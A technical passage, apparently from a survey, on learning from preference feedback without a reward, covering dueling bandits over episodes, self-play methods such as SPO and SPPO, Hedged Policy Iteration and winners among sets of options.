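More recent work looks for a similar equilibrium when training language models. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors. The sample sizes in the proof grow with the iteration number. As with PbOP, the bound depends on a coefficient that measures how hard the problem is to explore.

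### When preferences change between episodes

PbOP and OMLE assume that the evaluator's preferences stay the same. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, by Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, allows them to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the changes do not depend on what the learner does. It also uses a different kind of feedback, in which the learner shows two of $n$ options at each state and the evaluator picks one. The pair shown can affect the next state. For example, a recommender system might show two films at a time, and both could influence what the user wants next.

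The goal uses each option's Borda score at the current state, which measures the option against a random one from the list. The loss from showing a pair is one minus the average of the two scores. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed Markov policy in hindsight. This goal always exists, even if preferences are cyclic and change in every episode.

Borda scores are also easy to estimate. If the learner draws both options uniformly at random, one answer gives unbiased estimates of the scores of all $n$ options at that state. The scores are first shifted down by 1, so that they lie between $-1$ and 0. The estimate is then $-n$ for the first option if it loses, and 0 in all other cases. These estimates are noisy, but the errors average out over many answers.

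However, random comparisons often show bad options. The learner makes one with probability $\rho$ at each state it visits. This costs up to $\rho H^2T$ in total, because a bad pair at any of the $H$ steps can spoil the rest of the episode. A smaller $\rho$ reduces this cost but makes the estimates noisier, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{H|\mathcal{S}|nT/\rho}$. The two balance when $\rho$ shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, and with known transitions the regret is then of order

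$$(H^3|\mathcal{S}|n)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times for a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. Unknown transitions add only terms that grow more slowly, the largest of order $H|\mathcal{S}|n\sqrt{T}$.

Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. In their hard example, every comparison that helps identify the best option also moves the learner to states with higher losses for the rest of the episode. If the pair shown had no effect on the next state, the best possible regret would be smaller by a factor of $H^{1/3}$, or about 2.2 for ten steps.

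The algorithm that achieves this rate must solve an optimisation problem over all states in every episode. A second algorithm updates each state separately with a simple formula and ran faster in small experiments. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of $H^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, which is about 6.3 for ten steps and five options.

### Why these bounds don't carry over to trajectories

Tsuchiya and colleagues claim that state-wise and trajectory feedback do not reduce directly to each other. They support this by listing differences between the two settings and do not prove that a reduction is impossible, though the obvious attempts at one fail.

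Knowing which of two trajectories an evaluator prefers doesn't determine which action they prefer at any particular state. After their actions first differ, the trajectories may pass through different states, so there may be no later state at which to compare their actions. The evaluator's preferences at individual states also don't determine which trajectory they prefer. For example, a person may prefer the faster of two roads at every junction but dislike the complete route because it has too many turns.

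The environments also differ. In a trajectory duel, each policy runs in its own episode and its actions affect only its own states, whereas the state-wise setting has one sequence of states that both options can affect. This difference disappears only when an episode has a single state and a single step, because both settings are then dueling bandits.

Tsuchiya and colleagues leave trajectory comparisons with changing preferences to future work. PbOP's guarantee doesn't cover changing preferences, because PbOP fits a single function to old and new answers together. Wang and colleagues' method for final states is more robust to such changes, because the algorithm that each player runs already allows rewards to change. If preferences changed, each player would still do almost as well as the best fixed Markov policy against the opponents it faced, but the average policy might no longer be a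 von Neumann winner for the evaluator's current preferences.

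## Computing a policy that no other policy beats

When policies may randomise, a von Neumann winner always exists, and two players who learn against each other can find one. But training two players takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, because each player's target moves whenever the other changes. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one player learning against itself is enough, and calls the resulting algorithm SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization). SPPO is a different method, for language models, although some later work uses that name for SPO.

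### One policy playing itself

If both players start with the same policy and follow the same learning rule, their policies remain identical in every round. This is because swapping two trajectories only reverses the sign of the preference margin, so both players receive the same reward for the same trajectory and make the same update. The learner can therefore drop one player and let the other play against itself.

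In round $t$, the reward of a trajectory is its average win rate against the current policy,

$$r_t(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

When there is a short list of options, the learner keeps a probability $p_t(i)$ for each option and updates it by

$$p_{t+1}(i) \propto p_t(i)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(i)},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. This rule, known as Hedge, gradually moves probability to options that beat the current mixture.

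Take the cycle in which a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 70%, and c beats a 60%. Against an equal mixture of the three, a wins 60% of duels, c 47% and b 43%. With $\eta = 1$, the update raises a's probability from 33% to 37%. As a becomes more common, c wins more often because it beats a, and c eventually overtakes a. Then b overtakes c, a overtakes b, and the sequence repeats.

### Why the learner has to average

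The policy in the last round may therefore be far from the von Neumann winner, which plays a, b and c with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. In fact, Hedge moves away from it. Let $p^*$ be a winner that uses every option, and let $m_t(i)$ be option $i$'s preference margin against the current mixture. One round changes the KL divergence from $p^*$ to $p_t$ by

$$\log \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{\eta\, m_t(i)} \;\ge\; \eta \sum_i p_t(i)\, m_t(i) = 0,$$

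since a mixture has a margin of zero against itself. In the example, the first update raises the divergence from 0.143 to 0.146.

The average of all the mixtures does converge. Swamy and colleagues show that the largest margin by which any opponent can beat this average shrinks at the rate of regret divided by $T$. Hedge's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so its margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The result covers any learning rule whose regret grows more slowly than $T$.

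For episodes, averaging means picking one of the $T$ policies at random and following it until the episode ends. A single policy can replace this mixture if its actions can depend on the episode so far. A Markov policy generally can't, as the earlier mixture of "left, left" and "right, right" showed, so Swamy and colleagues' argument that a single policy can always replace the mixture doesn't hold for Markov policies in general.

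The version of SPO with a full guarantee therefore runs Hedge separately for every possible history. After $T$ rounds, no opponent beats the average policy by a margin of more than $2H\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal{A}|/T}$. With 10 steps and 4 actions, about 220,000 rounds guarantee that no opponent wins more than 55% of duels. Each round needs the exact expected win rate after every history and action.

Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate, of order $1/T$ up to logarithms, when one policy beats every other by at least some fixed margin and none of the others beats another by more than that margin. They present this as evidence that SPO loses nothing when a reward exists. But the condition is quite restrictive. Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2 and 0 already violate it, because the best option beats the second 73% of the time while the second beats the third 88% of the time. The bound is also proportional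 to the number of policies, which is enormous in most environments.

### SPO in practice

The practical version replaces these exact calculations with a short queue of recent trajectories:

1. Run the current policy once.
2. Compare the new trajectory with each of the 10 to 100 trajectories in the queue, and compute its win rate.
3. Give every step of the trajectory an equal share of that win rate as its reward.
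4. Update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue and remove the oldest.

Adapting an existing reinforcement learning system only requires changing how it labels trajectories. Rewards become outdated as the opponents in the queue change, so Swamy and colleagues stored less past experience when the queue was long. The queue also works only if all episodes pose the same task. If each episode starts from a different request, the learner must run the policy several times per request and compare the resulting trajectories.

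SPO needs many comparisons. In the experiments with a queue of 100, it used about a million per task, while the reward-model baseline used 2.5 million. At ten seconds each, a million comparisons would take a person nearly 2,800 hours. The evaluators in all the experiments were computer programs. With human evaluators, the designer would probably have to train a model to predict their preferences and let SPO query that model.

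### Experiments with cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues first tested SPO on three options with cyclic preferences. The von Neumann winner then chooses each option with probability proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. SPO's choices, averaged over a full run of 50 million steps, matched these probabilities almost exactly across several versions of the problem. The baseline, which kept refitting a Bradley–Terry reward to recent trajectories, usually ended up choosing a single option.

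The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that moves on a plane. The evaluator judged only where the robot finished. It preferred end points farther from the centre, up to a distance of 10, and its preferences among directions were circular, with each direction losing to those slightly ahead of it. The winner should finish far from the centre and in all directions equally often. During training, the robot's end point repeatedly swept around a circle of radius 10.

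This matches the theory's prediction for the average, but it also shows that a designer who stops training at some point gets a robot that favours one direction. Swamy and colleagues could not compute the winner for this task, so they don't measure how close SPO came to it. Their printed preference function also departs slightly from the theory, because when two trajectories both finish beyond the distance limit, each counts as beating the other on distance.

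In the other tests, which had no cycles, SPO learned at least as fast as the baseline when the evaluator always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward. When the evaluator sometimes gave the wrong answer, SPO did about as well as the baseline in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages out errors across many comparisons, whereas SPO passes them directly to the policy. This matters in real projects because human evaluators make mistakes.

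In the final test, the goal was to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the reward in the last quarter of the episode below a limit. A policy that behaves the same way throughout can earn at most four times the limit. SPO consistently earned more than that, while the baseline often did not. The baseline was at a disadvantage because its reward model scored single steps and could not represent a limit on one part of the episode.

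Swamy and colleagues also prove that a single fitted reward can fail to recover the von Neumann winner, using an example in which the winner plays three options with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Their proof gives the first and third options equal rewards, but a Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data would rate the third higher because it wins more duels in total. The conclusion still holds, because the von Neumann winner plays the first option more often than the third.

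### What one verdict per episode costs

Giving every step an equal share of the win rate doesn't change which policies are best, because the shares add up to the original win rate. But it gives the learner no information about which steps mattered.

Suppose an episode consists of $H$ independent choices, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the evaluator prefers the trajectory with more good choices. Changing one choice from bad to good raises the trajectory's win rate by about $0.56/\sqrt{H}$, which is 18 percentage points when $H = 10$ and 1.8 points when $H = 1{,}000$. Even if the learner knows every trajectory's win rate exactly, it needs about 40 trajectories with each version of the choice to detect the difference when $H = 10$, and about 4,100 when $H = 1{,}000$ (with 80% power at the 5% significance level). An evaluator who looked at that single choice could identify the better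 version immediately.

Many algorithms reduce this noise with a critic, a network that predicts future reward from the current state. Prediction is harder here because the reward at step 900 also depends on what happened at step 10. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found that splitting the win rate evenly still sped up learning considerably.

Another difficulty is that the best policy may need memory, as may randomising over whole episodes. SPO's guarantee covers policies that remember the full history, but its practical version searches among Markov policies. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that this substitution is unjustified.

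### Markov decision contests

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid both difficulties by changing what the evaluator compares. In their Markov decision contest, a margin $M$ compares one state-action pair with another, and the environment runs indefinitely. Let $x^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the long-run fraction of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The average margin of $\pi$ over $\pi'$ is

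$$\overline{M}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim x^{\pi},\; z' \sim x^{\pi'}}\big[M(z,z')\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are state-action pairs. In other words, the evaluator sees one random moment from each policy and compares the two. A policy is optimal if its average margin is at least zero against every other policy.

This formula depends only on the long-run fractions of time. A stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities whenever it visits a state, can achieve any set of fractions that a history-dependent policy can. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the fraction of time spent on that action in that state divided by the total fraction of time spent in that state. Some stationary policy is therefore optimal among all policies, including history-dependent ones. In the example with a, b and c, a robot that can choose any of the three at every step can draw a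 new choice each time with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7, instead of committing to one for a whole episode.

The result requires that every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of states, wherever it starts. A designer can guarantee this by giving every state a small probability of restarting the task.

### Finding the winner with a linear program

A standard method for solving games lists every deterministic policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead work directly with the fractions of time $x$ and solve

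$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,h,\kappa}\;\; & \kappa \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big) + \sum_{s''} P(s''\mid s',a')\,h(s'') - h(s') \ge \kappa \;\;\text{for all } s',a', \\
& \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\;\text{for all } s', \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad x \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line of constraints requires the policy to enter each state as often as it leaves. $\kappa$ is the margin the policy can secure against its strongest opponent, and it equals zero at the solution. The opponent must also obey the transition probabilities, so it can't simply stay in the most favourable state. The variables $h(s)$ account for this and play a role similar to state values in ordinary reinforcement learning.

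For 10 states and 4 actions, the program has 51 variables and 91 constraints. Its size grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, so it can be solved exactly in polynomial time. The designer must know the transition probabilities and the margin between every two state-action pairs, which in this example means estimating 780 margins.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger environments, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI), which resembles SPO but gives each step of a trajectory its own reward. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and then repeats three steps.

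- Estimate how often the current policy $\pi_t$ visits each state-action pair.
- Give each pair a reward equal to its average margin against a random moment of $\pi_t$, and add up the expected rewards that follow from it. The sum is the pair's value, $Q_t(s,a)$.
- Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\eta\, Q_t(s,a)}$ and rescale.

A policy's average margin against itself is zero, so these rewards average to zero in the long run. This keeps the infinite sum finite, provided the environment doesn't force the policy to visit states at fixed intervals.

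As in SPO, the successive policies may not converge. HPI therefore averages the fractions of time they spend on each state and action, and returns the stationary policy that produces those averages. This differs from averaging the action probabilities. Suppose one policy spends 90% of its time in a state and always goes left there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always goes right. The returned policy goes left on 90% of its visits to that state, whereas averaging the action probabilities would give 50%.

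After $T$ iterations, no opponent can beat the returned policy by more than

$$4 M_{\max}\, C \sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{A}|}{T}},$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the largest possible margin and $C$ reflects how long policies take to settle into their long-run behaviour. If margins are win probabilities minus one half, $M_{\max} = 1/2$, and the bound has the same form as SPO's with $C$ in place of $H$. In an environment where $C$ is 10 but episodes last 2,000 steps, HPI's bound needs 40,000 times fewer iterations to reach the same number. The two numbers measure different goals, however, and $C$ can itself be large in a big environment.

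### Preferences that no longer fit

An evaluator can't use judgments of single moments to express a preference about the whole trajectory, such as whether the reply matches the caller's language. Adding a summary of the episode to the state, like the counter of sharp stops, can solve this. But if the summary has to be the full history, a memoryless policy no longer has an advantage.

Comparing moments can also reverse a preference between whole trips. Suppose one robot's ride always has a quality of 5, while another's has a quality of 6 for 60% of the time and 0 for the rest. The second robot wins 60% of comparisons between random moments. A passenger who judges the trip by its average quality would choose the first robot every time, because its average is 5 and the second robot's is 3.6.

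The margin can partly fix this, because $M$ can measure how much better one moment is instead of a win probability. If the margins are differences in quality, the first robot wins by 1.4. Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest fitting $\sigma(M)$ to the evaluator's answers, which makes $M$ the log-odds of a preference. If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the contest then has the same optimal policies as the underlying reward. With cyclic preferences, the choice of scale changes the winning policy. In the example with a, b and c, using log-odds changes its probabilities from 29%, 14% and 57% to 25%, 12% and 64%.

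### The evidence from 13 control tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested HPI and a variant called HPI-Clip against SPO on 13 simulated robot tasks. Episodes lasted up to 2,048 steps, and each method trained for a million steps with 10 random seeds. They measured average performance over all of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise a method's score.

According to the main text, HPI's 95% confidence interval "either exceeds or overlaps" SPO's on 12 of 13 tasks, as does HPI-Clip's. An overlap is compatible with no difference, so this alone is weak evidence. The appendix contains stronger results. In the table, a method counts as clearly better or worse only when the intervals do not overlap.

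| Method | Clearly better than SPO | Overlapping | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI, true margins | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip, true margins | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI, learned margins | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip, learned margins | 9 | 3 | 1 |

In the last two rows, every method used a preference model trained on 100,000 simulated comparisons. The compared trajectories came from earlier runs that used the true margins, so the data already included the behaviour of fairly good policies. A learner that starts from nothing would not have such data.

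Only two of the 13 tasks had cyclic preferences. In the other 11, the margin was the difference between two ordinary rewards, in which case HPI-Clip makes the same kind of update as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards. Results on these 11 tasks mainly show the benefit of feedback on single steps over feedback averaged across an episode. An additional experiment by Colaço Carr and colleagues supports this reading, since performance fell in most environments as they averaged the feedback over longer stretches.

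HPI and HPI-Clip were clearly better than SPO on the two cyclic tasks. In one, a robot arm should trace a full circle. In the other, a walking robot should divide its time equally between being tall, fast and stable, because tall beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats tall. To measure how easily each policy could be beaten, the researchers trained a new opponent against it with PPO. A weak opponent would make a policy look harder to beat than it is, so they also checked plots of the robots' behaviour, which agreed with the estimates.

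With win rates as rewards, performance collapsed in easy tasks. All recent policies were nearly optimal, so a new trajectory could hardly ever beat the ones in the queue. Adding 100 random moments from the first policy to the comparisons solved this.

### Language models

A language model that answers a single prompt doesn't have the long-horizon problem, because its whole answer can count as one action. SPO then reduces to Hedge with a separate mixture for each prompt. But there are far too many possible answers to update their weights one by one.

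Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the Hedge update into a regression, and this is the method that the name SPPO properly refers to. The current model writes several answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the model's other answers. Training then adjusts the model so that

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \approx \eta\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big).$$

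With $\eta = 1$, an answer that wins 80% of the time becomes 1.35 times as likely. Exact Hedge rescales the probabilities for every prompt, which is impractical, so the method uses the constant $\eta/2$ instead. This constant is close to the exact value when $\eta$ is small, because the model's answers beat each other half the time on average.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known alternative, assumes a Bradley–Terry reward and trains the model to widen the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected answers. Wu and colleagues point out that this gap can widen without the preferred answer becoming more likely. SPPO instead sets a separate target for each answer.

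### Getting the final policy to converge

Nobody wants to store every version of a large language model and pick one at random for each prompt, so the final model has to be good by itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, achieves this by changing the goal. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\mu$, usually the model before training. The objective is

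$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $\nu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution satisfies $\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\nu}$. The penalty dampens the circling, and as Wu and colleagues report, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues has a guarantee for its final policy. The guarantee covers policies stored as a table of probabilities. For language models, the algorithm has to approximate a step by sampling one token at a time.

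The penalty also moves the solution away from the von Neumann winner. With an equal mixture as the reference and $\nu = 0.1$, the probabilities in the example with a, b and c change from 29%, 14% and 57% to 43%, 15% and 42%. Still, no opponent wins more than 51.7% of duels against the new mixture.

One way to remove this bias is to solve the penalised game repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference. If the von Neumann winner uses every option, each repetition reduces the KL divergence from the winner to the solution by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$. In the example, the divergence falls from 0.143 to 0.054 and then to 0.027, whereas an ordinary Hedge step increases it. But each repetition requires an accurate solution to the game, which a single training step against the old model doesn't provide.

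Swamy and colleagues mention another remedy for SPO, optimistic mirror descent. The learner then reacts to the latest change in win rates as well as to the win rates themselves, which also counteracts the circling. More recently, *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to make the final policy converge for language models, and *Multi-step Alignment as Markov Games* (2026) uses an optimistic method for tasks with several steps.

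He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, try to speed up convergence with momentum. After each round of training, their method moves the model a little further in the same direction. They prove that this accelerates both DPO and SPPO, but the result for SPPO assumes that one answer is better than the rest by a minimum gap. This assumption rules out the cycles that motivated the game. Momentum also increases the error from limited data.

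### Do the gains over reward-based training hold up?

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 60,000 prompts. They measured its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The win rate rose by more than 11 percentage points to 28.53%. The same method brought Llama-3-8B to 38.77%. They also report better results than repeated rounds of DPO on three other benchmarks, where they say DPO's performance tended to fall as training continued.

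He and colleagues got a different result with the same Mistral model. Their method, applied to DPO, reached 31.73% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they report as 1.78 points above ordinary repeated DPO. Repeated DPO therefore scored 29.95%, higher than SPPO's 28.53%. These figures come from separate training runs, so they don't establish that DPO is better, but they suggest that details of training can matter as much as whether the method assumes a reward.

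Colaço Carr and colleagues nevertheless write in 2026 that methods based on pairwise preferences "consistently outperform" reward-based ones in short tasks, citing four papers from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark comparison is a weak test of that claim partly because it measures the win rate against one fixed opponent, while a von Neumann winner is supposed to do well against every opponent. A better test would run duels between the models trained with and without a reward, then train new models to beat each of them.

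### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the evaluator may care about the outcome of the whole exchange, so credit assignment is again a problem. Memory is less of a problem, because the model receives the transcript so far as input. If the transcript is the state, even a Markov policy has access to the full history. But there are far too many possible transcripts for the linear program.

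According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024), by Shani and colleagues, uses preferences between final states. When the final state is the complete transcript, the evaluator can take every turn into account, but the learner receives only one verdict for the conversation. *Multi-step Alignment as Markov Games* instead uses a preference at every turn, judged together with everything said before. This assigns credit more precisely, but it requires more comparisons and an evaluator who can judge an unfinished conversation.

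Colaço Carr and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments because they use a penalised objective. The results for long robot tasks therefore don't show whether HPI would do better than these methods in long conversations. A designer could test this by giving each method the same number of human labels and the same reference model, then holding duels between the final models.

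## Sets of trajectories when no reward exists

The methods for rankings and set winners assumed a score, while the methods for evaluators without a score used only duels. Combining larger sets with general preferences is straightforward if the evaluator judges every pair in the set, but much harder if the evaluator names only the best trajectory.

### Judging every pair

*Human-in-the-loop* extends PbOP to sets with an algorithm called PbOP+. In each round, the learner runs $k$ policies once each, and the evaluator gives a separate verdict on each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of trajectories. Regret adds up the lost duels of all $k$ policies:

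$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(f^*(\pi^*,\pi_t^i)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

The least-squares fit and the confidence sets now use every pair from every past round. The test for staying in the candidate set doesn't change. From the candidates, PbOP+ picks the $k$ policies that maximise the total uncertainty over all pairs,

$$\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{E}\big[b_t(\tau_i,\tau_j)+c_t(\tau_i)+c_t(\tau_j)\big].$$

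With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{P}}\,H\,k\,T\log(N_{\mathcal{P}}/\delta)}+\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\,T\log(N_{\mathcal{F}}/\delta)}.$$

The preference term does not grow with $k$, even though the regret covers $k$ policies. PbOP+ could have run $\pi^*$ in place of any policy it chose, and the swap would not have raised the total uncertainty. The regret of a round is therefore at most a constant times the total uncertainty over pairs, divided by $k-1$. The total uncertainty summed over all rounds grows only like $k\sqrt{T}$.

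For a fixed number of episodes, increasing the number of trajectories per round from two to ten divides the preference term by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, and leaves the transition term unchanged. Larger rounds save episodes but not human effort. By this bound, 4,500 verdicts are equally useful however the learner collects them, but collecting them takes 9,000 episodes in separate duels and 1,000 in rounds of ten.

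The printed proof does not account for the learner choosing all the pairs in a round before it receives any of the comparison results. Correcting this appears to add only a term that grows with $k$ but not with $T$.

Chen and colleagues leave rankings of the $k$ trajectories to future work. Their proof requires each pairwise comparison's outcome to have the right probability regardless of the other outcomes in the round. A ranking breaks this condition, because if it places a above b and b above c, it must place a above c. PbOP+ also makes the same assumption about $\pi^*$ as PbOP and, like PbOP, lacks an efficient search.

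### Choosing from a set without scores

In PbOP+, the evaluator only compares pairs of trajectories, so a function of two trajectories is enough to describe the evaluator's preferences. That function is not enough when the evaluator picks one trajectory from a larger set, because without a score for each trajectory, every set can have its own choice probabilities. A hundred trajectories form only 4,950 pairs, but they form 75,287,520 sets of five, each of which could need separate probabilities.

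Choices from sets of trajectories can also contradict pairwise comparisons. Suppose route A is the fastest, route B is the smoothest, and route C is nearly as fast as A and nearly as smooth as B.

| Share of evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | A, C, B |
| 33% | B, C, A |
| 32% | C first, then A and B in either order |

C beats A in 65% of duels and B in 67%, so it is the Condorcet winner. But when evaluators name the best of all three, 35% choose A, 33% choose B and only 32% choose C. This happens without anyone making a mistake or changing their mind, because evaluators whose favourite is B vote for C when the only options are A and C.

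The duels therefore don't determine how often evaluators would choose C from the set. If every evaluator ranks the trajectories, duel results of 65% and 67% are compatible with C being the first choice of anywhere from 32% to 65% of evaluators. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to these two results would predict 49%.

The designer's choice should depend on how the policy will be used. If a company plans to replace its current route with a single new one, the duels are relevant, and C is the best choice. If it plans to list all three routes in an app and wants the one that most customers will pick, it should choose A.

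### What goes wrong when the data are pooled

Rank-breaking counts the winner of a set as having beaten each of the other members. In the example, C gets 48% of the answers that name A or C, and 49% of those that name B or C. A learner that collected only set winners would infer that C loses to both A and B, and a Plackett–Luce fit would rank C last.

If the learner pools set winners with duels, the result depends on their proportions. With equal numbers of three-way queries and duels between A and C, C's pooled share against A is 58% instead of 65%. With more than ten three-way queries per duel, C falls behind A.

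This makes it risky to start with the winners of large sets and switch to duels later, though doing so is sensible under Plackett–Luce. The estimated preferences would drift as the mix of questions changed, even if the evaluators' preferences stayed the same. The designer could avoid this by fitting each set size separately. The designer could also collect full rankings, since the pairwise comparisons within them reproduce the 65% and 67% as long as people's rankings don't change with the set.

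### Set choices built from duels

Bandit research has several ways to make choices from sets manageable when the learner picks options directly from a list of $n$. In some work on "multi-dueling" bandits, the learner shows a set of options but receives feedback as duels, or pairwise comparisons, within that set.

In other versions, the learner sees only a winner but assumes that duel probabilities produced it. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses the pairwise-subset choice model,

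$$P(i \mid S)=\sum_{j\in S,\,j\ne i}\frac{2\,P(i\succ j)}{k(k-1)}.$$

This is the same as drawing two options from the set at random and reporting the winner of their duel. For the three routes, the model predicts that C is chosen 44% of the time, but its actual share is 32%. Even an option that wins every duel is chosen in only $2/k$ of queries, or 20% for sets of ten, although an evaluator who looked at all ten would presumably always pick it.

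Conversely, the learner can recover duel probabilities from set winners. It fills the set with copies of two options, $x$ and $y$, and records whether a copy of $x$ wins. With five copies of each, a copy of $x$ wins with probability $0.22+0.56\,P(x\succ y)$, so the learner can solve for $P(x\succ y)$. But when $x$ and $y$ are about equally good, each such observation gives about 31% as much information as an ordinary duel. If this model is right, duels are the better choice for a designer who is free to choose the set size.

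A learner that works with set winners also needs a goal. *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) aims for the Borda winner because it always exists.

### An option that wins every set

*Choice Bandits* (Agarwal, Johnson and Agarwal, 2020) allows each set to have its own choice probabilities but assumes a generalised Condorcet winner, which is an option that evaluators choose more often than any other in every set of up to $k$ options that contains it. Such a winner exists whenever one option has the highest score under Plackett–Luce or other models that add independent noise from a common distribution to each score. The condition also permits choices that no score explains, but the three routes violate it, because C wins the duels and A wins the set of three.

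Their algorithm, Winner Beats All (WBA), picks an anchor option and shows it with up to $k-1$ options that the anchor seems to beat. For each of these options, it records the share of answers that chose the option over the anchor, counting only answers that chose one of the two. WBA uses these shares instead of estimating the choice probabilities for each set, and for 100 options it needs at most 9,900 of them. It stops showing an option once there is strong enough evidence that others beat it, but can bring it back later.

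WBA pools answers from different sets, which misled the learner in the route example. Pooling is safe here because the winner's share against any rival is above one half in every set. For example, if the share is 60% in some sets and 52% in others, the pooled share is still above 50%. The pooled share for two other options may mean very little, but the proof needs reliable estimates only for pairs that include the winner.

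If $i^*$ is the winner, the regret of showing a set $S$ is

$$r(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\Big(P(i^*\mid S\cup\{i^*\})-P(i\mid S\cup\{i^*\})\Big).$$

For fixed margins between the winner and its rivals, WBA's total regret is at most of order $n^2\log n+n\log T$. On some problems, every algorithm whose regret grows slowly on all problems has regret of at least order $n\log T$. Neither bound contains the set size $k$, but $k$ can affect regret through the margins.

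Suppose the winner gets 51% of the choices in every set, and the others split the remaining 49% equally. Showing the winner with one other option adds 0.02 to the regret, while showing it with four adds 1.55. But the learner can identify the winner much sooner from sets of five, because the winner leads each other option by 51% to 12% instead of 51% to 49%. In simulations, Agarwal and colleagues found lower total regret with $k=5$ than with $k=2$ on this problem and several others, including choice models built from people's sushi rankings and from ballots in an Irish election.

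### Finding that option with few sets

*Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) studies how many queries a learner needs to identify the winner when only its final answer counts. The winner needs to lead only in sets of exactly $k$ options. With $k=3$, route A is therefore the generalised Condorcet winner, although it loses 65% of its duels against C. A designer who adopts this goal should set $k$ to the number of options that people will choose from.

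Their algorithm, DKWT (Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Tournament), shows the evaluator one set of $k$ options repeatedly until it can identify with high confidence the one chosen most often. It then discards the others and shows that option with $k-1$ new ones. A generalised Condorcet winner is the most frequent choice in every set that contains it, so it stays in the tournament once it enters. With 100 options and sets of five, DKWT uses 25 of the 75 million possible sets.

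Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is of order

$$\frac{n}{k\,h^2},$$

where $h$ is the smallest lead of the most popular option over the runner-up in any set. If the evaluator follows Plackett–Luce, another algorithm needs fewer queries by a factor of $1/k+h$, and $h$ then concerns only sets that contain the overall winner. For $n=100$, $k=5$ and $h=0.1$, the two expressions are 2,000 and 600, before constants and logarithms. Lower bounds of the same orders show that the general problem really is harder.

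Larger sets do not necessarily help, despite the $k$ in the denominator, because the lead usually shrinks as sets grow. When options are nearly equal, $h$ is roughly proportional to $1/k$. The Plackett–Luce expression then does not depend on $k$, which agrees with Saha and Gopalan's finding that larger sets give no advantage in the worst case when only the winner is reported. The general expression grows in proportion to $k$.

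In a simulation with five options and Plackett–Luce weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, DKWT took about 44,000 queries on average with sets of three and 32,000 with sets of four. An algorithm by Saha and Gopalan with a similar guarantee took about 1.6 billion and 260 million queries, respectively. Even with only five options, DKWT needed far too many queries for one human evaluator.

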